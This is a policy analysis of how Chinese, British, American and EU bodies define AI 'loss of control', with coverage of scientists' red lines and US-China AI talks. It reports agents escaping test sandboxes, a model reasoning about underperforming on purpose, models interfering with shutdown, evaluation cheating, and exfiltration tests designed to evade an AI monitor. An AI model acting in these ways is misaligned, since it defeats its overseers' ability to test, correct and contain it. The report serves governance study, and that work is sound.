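Definitions also differ on whether people can lose control by giving it away. A government might hand more and more decisions to AI because its rivals do, until nobody understands the decisions well enough to reverse them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts this passive form as loss of control, but the international report's section on loss of control covers only systems that actively undermine control. Li does not discuss this case, but it would fit Li's definition because the government could no longer effectively oversee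 its systems.

### Three test cases

The practical differences are easier to see with a drone, a chatbot and an agent:

| Definition | A drone loses its operator's signal | A chatbot gives out weapons knowledge | An agent leaves its test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISS glossary | Yes, while nobody can intervene | Yes, as a separately listed sense | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No, unless a general-purpose model flies it | Probably not | Yes, if read literally |
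| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Stix and colleagues | A deviation at most | No, unless the AI system itself causes the disaster | Usually a deviation |

Suppose the drone uses AI to navigate while it surveys a field. It loses its radio link, then flies home and lands, as its designers planned. Nobody can direct it for a few minutes, and Li's definition covers those minutes because it sets no minimum duration.

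Stix and colleagues found that in aviation "loss of control" can refer to a remote pilot being unable to command an unmanned aircraft. The international report would exclude the drone on two grounds. Its navigation system is not general-purpose AI, and its operator regains control easily. If the drone were armed and kept attacking after losing the signal, Li's answer would stay the same, but under Apollo's scheme the answer would depend on the damage.

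The chatbot is the hardest case for Li's definition. If the developer allowed such answers, neither half of the definition applies, so Li has to list the case separately. If the developer had trained the chatbot to refuse and a user tricked it into answering, whether the definition applies depends on whose intentions count, because the chatbot did what the user wanted but not what the developer intended.

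TC260 fears a loss of control over weapons knowledge that other people may pick up. In Western AI safety this counts as misuse, and Britain's institute tests for it separately from loss of control. The Chinese usage has parallels in older English-language fields, where "loss of control" can also refer to something dangerous that others may pick up. In the nuclear industry it can refer to missing radioactive material, and in defence it can refer to lost or stolen information.

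An agent that leaves its test environment, as in the July 2026 incident, meets both parts of Li's definition because it does not run as intended and its testers cannot properly supervise it outside the environment. The EU Code, read literally, also covers it because its developer cannot reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues argue against this reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the European market.

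They would call most such escapes deviations, though they accept that some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. If the agent copied itself to servers in several countries and people had to shut down critical services to remove it, the case would become bounded loss of control. It would probably also meet the international report's definition.

An agreement to share reports of "loss of control" would therefore work badly if each side kept its own definition. A Chinese laboratory using Li's definition could report all three cases, while a foreign one using the international report's might report none. A safer agreement would list the events to report, such as an agent reaching an outside network without permission.

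### Does a runaway AI have to be self-aware?

In TC260's 2025 scenario, AI acquires resources and copies itself before it becomes self-aware, so even on TC260's account, self-awareness does not start the trouble. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the scenario's heading, which Li quotes, because it puts the awakening of "self-awareness" before AI's escape from human control. The Chinese heading has quotation marks around "self-awareness", which may mean that the drafters did not want readers to take the word literally.

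Li used this scenario as a reference but rightly left self-awareness out of the definition. A computer worm spreads between machines and can be very hard to remove, yet nobody thinks it is conscious. People could also hand over their decisions to systems with no inner life. Stix and colleagues add that a disaster could begin with a malfunction, even if the system has no goal of its own that conflicts with people's goals.

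The international report lists seven abilities that could help a system escape control:

- acting on its own over long tasks
- deceiving people
- inferring what people believe and want
- situational awareness
- evading oversight
- persuading people
- copying and adapting itself

According to a note to the list, these definitions concern only a system's observable behavior and make no assumption about whether it is conscious or has experiences.

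Situational awareness is the closest match for the Chinese term. It means that a system can obtain and use information about itself, how people might modify it, and where it is running. A system can do this whether or not it is conscious of itself. In one test, evaluators told OpenAI's o3 model that a high score on dangerous tasks might lead them to remove some of its abilities. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this was a test and that it should do badly on purpose.

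This practical kind of self-knowledge matters for some forms of the risk. A model can behave differently in a test only if it recognises the test, and can copy its own files only if it can identify them. Such self-knowledge matters much less when an agent wipes a disk by mistake.

The evidence that models have situational awareness is disputed. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control and rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". The evidence is hard to interpret because a model may answer questions about itself correctly by recalling facts it memorised in training. More generous scoring could have changed the rating to "weakly plausible", and stricter scoring could have changed it to "highly implausible". The international report, by contrast, says that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues covered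 systems available up to mid-2025, so their rating is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. TC260 has since cited cases of models that recognised tests.

The paper's other ratings are relevant to TC260's wording. It rated self-replication, another step in the Chinese scenario, "speculative" because the only two studies conflicted. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, and was rated "weakly plausible". There is no sign that TC260's drafters used this research, and the paper appeared a month after Framework 3.0. But by dropping self-awareness and self-replication and adding deception, the drafters brought their clause on models' behaviour closer to the evidence.

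Regulators can already check whether a model behaves differently when it has signs that it is being tested, without waiting for proof of self-awareness, which might never come.

### What the institutes are supposed to do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of the UK government's institute, names loss of control as one of four priorities for testing models. It describes this as a risk that human overseers can no longer effectively constrain a system's behaviour. The relevant abilities include deceiving operators, replicating without help and adapting to attempts to intervene. Britain also wanted to track the use of AI to build more powerful AI, nearly three years before TC260 wrote of a "self-accelerating" trend.

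The institute has since replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, but it still works on loss of control. According to the AI Security Institute's *About*, it studies how well AI systems can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade control. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a set of 50 tasks that test the skills a system would need to replicate itself across the internet. In one task, a model has to smuggle out a model's files while completing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing. The institute also plans to study how AI companies could lose control of systems on their own premises. Its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* names misuse and loss of control as the targets of its technical work.

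By contrast, the US commerce secretary announced in June 2025 that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's new name follows an executive order that told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. The change does not mean the centre has started to worry about superintelligence. The opening description of its job is almost identical to the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

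NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which sets out the centre's current remit, does not name loss of control. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines foreign systems for hidden backdoors and defends American companies against what it considers burdensome foreign regulation. In March 2026, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre, which included wider adoption of American AI and competition with China but not loss of control.

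| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control named? | No; the launch document has "catastrophic or existential risks" and "controllable" AI | Yes, in the founding document and current work | No |
| Who is answerable to government? | The founders claim government support, but no ministry is publicly responsible | The institute, as part of the science and technology department | The centre, as part of NIST in the Commerce Department |
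| Who tests models? | Some members, on their own account | The institute, before and after release | The centre, under voluntary agreements with companies |
| Can it block a release? | No known power | No | The remit mentions no such power |

France and India, whose launches also left out loss of control, spread the job among existing organisations as China does, according to Singer and colleagues.

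The American silence on loss of control is less complete than the table suggests. The phrase "such as" in the American wording leaves room for other risks, and since July 2026 it has been hard to argue that the risk of an AI system breaking out of a test is not demonstrable. The centre's research blog has an article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is behaviour closely related to the incident. NIST also lists new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, before a model has any users. Officials can work on parts of the problem as cybersecurity or reliable testing without calling it loss of control.

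The British mandate is the clearest of the three, but it gives the institute little power. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its influence comes from the companies' cooperation, its expertise and its place in government. A minister presented its founding document to Parliament, so legislators know which department to question. It is not clear which Chinese official would have to explain if CnAISDA did nothing.

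### Why a framework is not a remit

TC260's framework names loss of control and CAISI's mandate does not. This is weak evidence that China takes the risk more seriously than the United States, because the framework lists risks, while the mandate sets out an agency's tasks. TC260 can add a risk without hiring anyone, and it leaves the countermeasures mostly to companies and ministries. When Britain made loss of control one of its institute's priorities, it also took on building tests and finding people to run them.

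Omissions from a list of risks also mean something different from omissions from an institute's remit. If TC260 had left runaway AI out of a general list of AI risks, that would suggest its experts did not think the risk important. But a risk may be missing from an institute's remit only because the government gave the subject to another body or prefers another label.

A fairer comparison would put TC260's framework beside NIST's risk management framework or the EU Code of Practice. The Code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess and mitigate, which is a stricter requirement than anything in the Chinese framework, which is only guidance. Britain's testing priorities are best compared with what Chinese laboratories test for.

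The work of the British institute has several homes in China:

| Work | In Britain | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for severe risks | AI Security Institute | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, CAICT, BAAI and apparently Beijing-AISI |
| Drafting guidance and standards | The institute contributes best practices and protocols | TC260, with research bodies and companies |
| Advising government on AI risks | AI Security Institute | CAICT, CCID and Tsinghua experts, among others |
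| Talking to foreign institutes | AI Security Institute | CnAISDA, as well as individual laboratories and universities |

Beijing-AISI functions like a Western institute but serves only the city of Beijing. Singer and colleagues found that evaluations by the association's members range from testing for outputs that China considers harmful to its national image to testing for advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear. When a Chinese member is said to have "tested a model for safety", readers therefore learn little about loss of control until the member publishes the tests.

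The British institute now has £66 million a year, and companies give it access to leading models before release. Its American counterpart has similar arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. These arrangements are voluntary, so the Western institutes, like the Shanghai laboratory, depend on companies' willingness to cooperate.

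China is better placed than Britain to require tests for deception or self-replication, because its 2023 rules on generative AI already require companies to assess their models, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. The CAC could add such tests to those assessments without a new institute. But it would need effective tests, and the people who know most about them work in laboratories over which the CAC has no publicly known authority.

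## Loss of control in China's international AI dialogue

Chinese scientists and diplomats have signed many international statements about human control of AI without first agreeing with their foreign partners on what the terms mean. The scientists have gone further than the diplomats, joining Western colleagues since 2023 in warning of AI systems that copy themselves, deceive their makers and seek power. Government statements are vaguer. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed on talks and a warning channel for AI incidents, but their public statements do not define "incident".

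### What the scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between senior researchers from China and the West. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first one in England in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They recommended that governments set red lines for AI and require the immediate termination of any system that crossed one, "including all copies". That wording covers a system that keeps running on somebody else's machines, a case that TC260 did not address in its one-click control two years later.

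At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. One concerns AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. The other four concern what a system does by itself, and TC260 has since covered similar ground:

| Red line proposed in Beijing, March 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | Self-replication, as a future possibility | Recursive self-improvement, as a trend to watch |
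| Unduly increasing its power and influence | Seeking external power | Taking permissions and resources without authorisation |
| Carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | Only attacks by people who misuse AI | Attacks that nobody ordered |
| Misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines | Not mentioned | Deceiving testers and hiding abilities |

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell from the West, and Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi from China. In early 2024 they wrote down much of what TC260 did not include until 2026, though TC260's drafters may have identified the same risks independently.

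The red lines are less exact than they look. One says an AI system may not "unduly" increase its power, so somebody would have to decide how much is undue. The rule on copying is much easier to apply because it depends on whether a person approved the copy.

Two months later, in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and others published the *Science* article that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Yao, Zhang and Xue were co-authors, as was Gao Qiqi, a Chinese political scientist. The article called for governments to be ready to license the most capable systems, restrict their autonomy, and halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. It also called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Well-known Chinese scientists had therefore supported stopping AI development under some conditions more than two years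 before the foreign ministry dismissed an American call to slow it down.

At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, participants warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" could lead to catastrophe for all of humanity. They proposed agreements between states to prepare for AI emergencies, and asked developers to prove their most capable models safe before deploying them. In Shanghai in July 2025, a group that included Hinton and Yao wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. TC260 made a similar point fourteen months later, when it cited models that had interfered with their own shutdown.

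None of these people signed on behalf of the Chinese government, not even Fu, the former vice minister. The scientists could be specific because their signatures didn't commit any ministry or company. Their statements still gave officials in both countries wording that respected people on the other side had already accepted, which is useful when neither government wants to be seen adopting the other's ideas.

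### What governments signed

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the closest China has come to naming loss of control in an agreement with Western governments. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. "Issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", but "alignment with human intent" shows that the signatories were concerned about AI systems themselves as well as criminals who use them.

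At the next summit, in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described in more detail systems that "evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating without permission. Chinese representatives attended, but China did not sign the ministers' statement. This is weak evidence that China rejected their description of the risk, since TC260 included self-replication in its own framework less than four months later. The politics of a Western-led process are at least as likely to be the reason.

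In July 2023, fourteen months before TC260's first framework, Chinese Ambassador Zhang Jun warned the UN Security Council against letting AI become a runaway horse, an old Chinese image for something that has slipped out of control. He said that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments.

China has been much more cautious in the texts it has asked other countries to support. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries, including the United States, sponsored it. The resolution uses the standard UN phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and does not raise the possibility of AI escaping control.

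China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, also proposes safety measures without naming loss of control. Its 13 points cover subjects such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use, standards and help for poorer countries, and its principles include AI that is "safe and controllable" (安全可控). In the point on safety, the government calls for risk assessments, graded management, testing and sharing information about threats, all of which would help against loss of control. Seven weeks after the plan came out, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its five principles for domestic AI governance.

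| Text | Who agreed to it | Does it name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | Almost: "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | In substance: AI that evades human oversight |
| China's UN resolution, July 2024 | The General Assembly | No, only "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
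| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | China | No, only "safe and controllable" AI |
| China-US understandings, September 2026 | China and the United States | No, only "risks and benefits" and "incidents" |

The domestic and foreign texts probably differ more because of their readers than because of secrecy. Many developing countries have little advanced AI of their own and want computing power, training and a say in the rules. A plan that opened with human extinction would give them less reason to support China. But Chinese developers already have models that might misbehave.

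The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the same conference in 2025, could also help its members adopt common tests or report dangerous failures. But the best-documented escapes of 2026 involved American models, and the organisation has no way to get information about them from American companies. To address loss of control, China needs a channel to the US government more than another member for the organisation.

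Chinese diplomats also apply the demand for human control to weapons. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Sun was concerned with what states might do to each other, which is also the subject on which China and the United States first agreed on wording.

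### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this statement. The two leaders also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

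The understanding addresses passive loss of control, in which people hand a decision to a machine. A government might automate part of its nuclear forces because it fears its leaders would have too little time to respond to an attack. The remedy is to require that a person make the decision.

The promise would not be broken if an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike because of the report, since a human would have made the decision. The two leaders also did not agree on which warning systems may use AI, or on any way to check what the other side had automated. Even so, the promise was specific enough that an outright violation would be easy to describe, which is hard to say of the general demand that AI "always remain under human control".

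### The dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, or "pacing", in which developers would hold back the most capable systems so that safety work could keep up. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports Amodei's prediction that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

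In the same essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad.

The state-run newspaper Global Times attacked the essay on Sunday. On Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American warning about runaway AI, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The same day, TC260, another part of the Chinese state, released Framework 3.0, which included reports of models resisting shutdown and breaking out of tests.

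The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a Chinese official could agree with all of TC260's framework and still refuse Amodei's terms. In the sentence that Castillo and Chan quote, Guo does not deny that AI could escape control or discuss whether slower development would make it safer. He was answering a question about an essay that also called for restrictions on China. From Beijing's perspective, Amodei was asking China to help slow the race while asking his own government to make sure that China stayed behind.

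China also gives up much less by naming loss of control as a risk than it would by slowing AI development. Regulators can tell companies to limit an agent's permissions or keep a human in charge of important decisions without stopping them from building better models. A slowdown would affect the models themselves, and if every country held its position, the leading country would stay ahead. Chinese leaders have also made innovation the first priority. Many Chinese experts think limits on computing power and access would be enough to contain a dangerous system.

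There are good replies to the Chinese objection. Amodei's interest in selling American AI does not make the danger less real, and TC260's own account of the danger relied on reports from the AI industry. The *Science* article, whose Chinese co-authors had no reason to protect an American lead, had also called for governments to be able to halt development. A slowdown by American companies alone would do little about a Chinese model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around a British testing sandbox in August.

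The case for combining pacing with chip controls is that a company or country can risk slowing down only if its rivals are not about to overtake it. With a one-year lead, it could spend several months on safety and still be ahead. This argument is coherent for an American audience, but it gives a Chinese official no reason to agree, because the plan works only while China is behind.

Events since then have made the Chinese suspicion harder to answer. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US government had thus moved closer to Amodei's proposals on chips, but it had not taken up a slowdown, and in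 September Trump had responded to calls for one by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

China's foreign ministry was one obstacle to pacing, but perhaps not the main one. Trump did not want a mutual slowdown. An American president who did could have offered, for example, easier access to chips in exchange for limits that both sides could check. Nobody tested whether Beijing would have refused a proposal without the restrictions.

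### A dialogue with two names

Less than two weeks after the dispute, the two governments agreed to talk about AI anyway. They had made a start during trade negotiations in the United States a few days before Xi's visit. The commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). ("First" applies only to that mechanism, since the Geneva talks were earlier.)

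Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own version of what he and Trump had agreed. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together, which makes the differences easy to see:

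| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list of understandings does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. According to the official Chinese account, Xi again spoke of AI and Trump of super intelligence in Shenzhen two months later.

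The disagreement is mostly about Trump's preferred wording, but it could confuse outsiders, because a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" sounds like a negotiation about the future systems that Zeng Yi fears. In the American text, "Super Intelligence" means all AI, so the title would fit a meeting about chatbots and fraud equally well.

Neither version of the understanding mentions human control in its passage on AI, although Xi called for it during the visit. The two governments agreed to exchange views, and the Chinese text gives the benefits of AI the same weight as the risks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts told the broadcaster that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

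The incident channel is the more practical of the two results. Some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Those questions were still open in mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

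Three hypothetical cases suggest how much depends on the threshold:

- A Chinese agent leaves a test and breaks into an American hospital's computers. Both governments would probably want a call at once, because the hospital needs to know what is attacking it.
- An American model interferes with its own shutdown in a laboratory but never leaves the building. A warning would help Chinese developers of similar models. It would also reveal what the American company was working on, so Washington might keep quiet.
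- Criminals download a Chinese model and use it to attack American banks. The model is doing what its users ask. Washington might still call this an AI incident, while Beijing might treat it as an ordinary crime by people it has never met.

The channel also depends on companies to inform governments, which cannot pass on warnings they have not received. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia that an agent had entered a government-run website. Neither of the published passages on the channel requires companies to report to their own governments first.

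### Did the November meeting take place?

There is no public confirmation that the dialogue held its promised session in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, but their conversation was not a working session of officials who know how to test models.

China disclosed little about the dialogue before the first meeting. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to keep communicating with the United States through the AI dialogue and other frameworks, and that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported. When a Bloomberg journalist asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning told the journalist to ask the "competent department", without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

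Trade negotiators held the September exchange. The published accounts of the dialogue describe no role for the CAC, which supervises AI services, or for CnAISDA, which presents itself as China's representative to foreign institutes. If trade officials run the dialogue, they will need to bring in people who understand how a model might hide its abilities.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out a much fuller agenda than the one in the September texts. He said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also wanted them to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

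Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at the leaders' meeting Xi called for closer coordination "to guard against security risks" of AI and to keep it always under human control. In the same account, Trump asked for more cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence. It does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, a date for one, or any exchange of testing methods.

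The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention such an agreement. The Reuters report of the interview, as carried by AsiaOne, does not mention a joint text.

If Xi agreed to this, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. An air defence system that shoots down a single drone by itself would break the first version but probably not the other two. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a soldier who has two seconds to approve a machine's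 choice of target is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

By early December the two governments had discussed AI twice at the highest level and once among trade officials. No public record shows that the technical exchange Bessent described had begun. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the shared wording has made possible

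The phrase "human control" has been useful mainly because China and the United States can both use it without giving up anything they care about. Xi's demand that AI stay under human control sounds almost the same as Bessent's hope of keeping human judgment in command. Neither man had to accept the other's political system or say how fast AI should develop. Officials who disagreed about chips, trade and Taiwan could still end a meeting with something they agreed on.

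It may also have made the warning channel easier to justify at home. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Because a channel for emergencies restricts nobody, a president can present it as common sense, but it also does nothing to make an emergency less likely.

The broad wording hides a disagreement about what has to stay under control. The official English version of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen uses "security risks", probably a translation of the broad word *anquan*. An American official may bring a list of dangerous model behaviours to the talks and find that the Chinese list begins with American models that could attack China's power grid, the kind of danger the security minister, Chen Yixin, had warned about.

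Bessent, in turn, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Each government describes the other's AI as a threat and its own as part of the defence. Talks about loss of control could easily turn into an argument about which country's models are dangerous.

*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), an official commentary on the new dialogue published by China Economic Net, gives some idea of what Chinese readers expect from it. The commentary lists disinformation, privacy leaks, discrimination and malicious misuse as the first risks. It then suggests that the two countries discuss the limits of AI's use, systems that are "safe and controllable", and how to handle sudden dangers. It ends with the principle that AI should be "controlled by humans and serve humans" but never uses the word *shikong*. An American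 who read it in translation might take "controllable" as a reference to runaway AI, though the risks it lists are mainly familiar harms.

The two sides also disagree about who should make the rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, Mao Ning had responded to an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains by saying that AI belonged to all of humanity and that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China wants the rules made mainly through the UN, where it can count on the support of many developing countries. The Trump administration prefers deals with partners it has chosen, and treats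 China as a partner only for emergencies.

Cooperation on a real incident has so far not required a shared definition of loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the American platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for investigating the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Two months later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for such cases.
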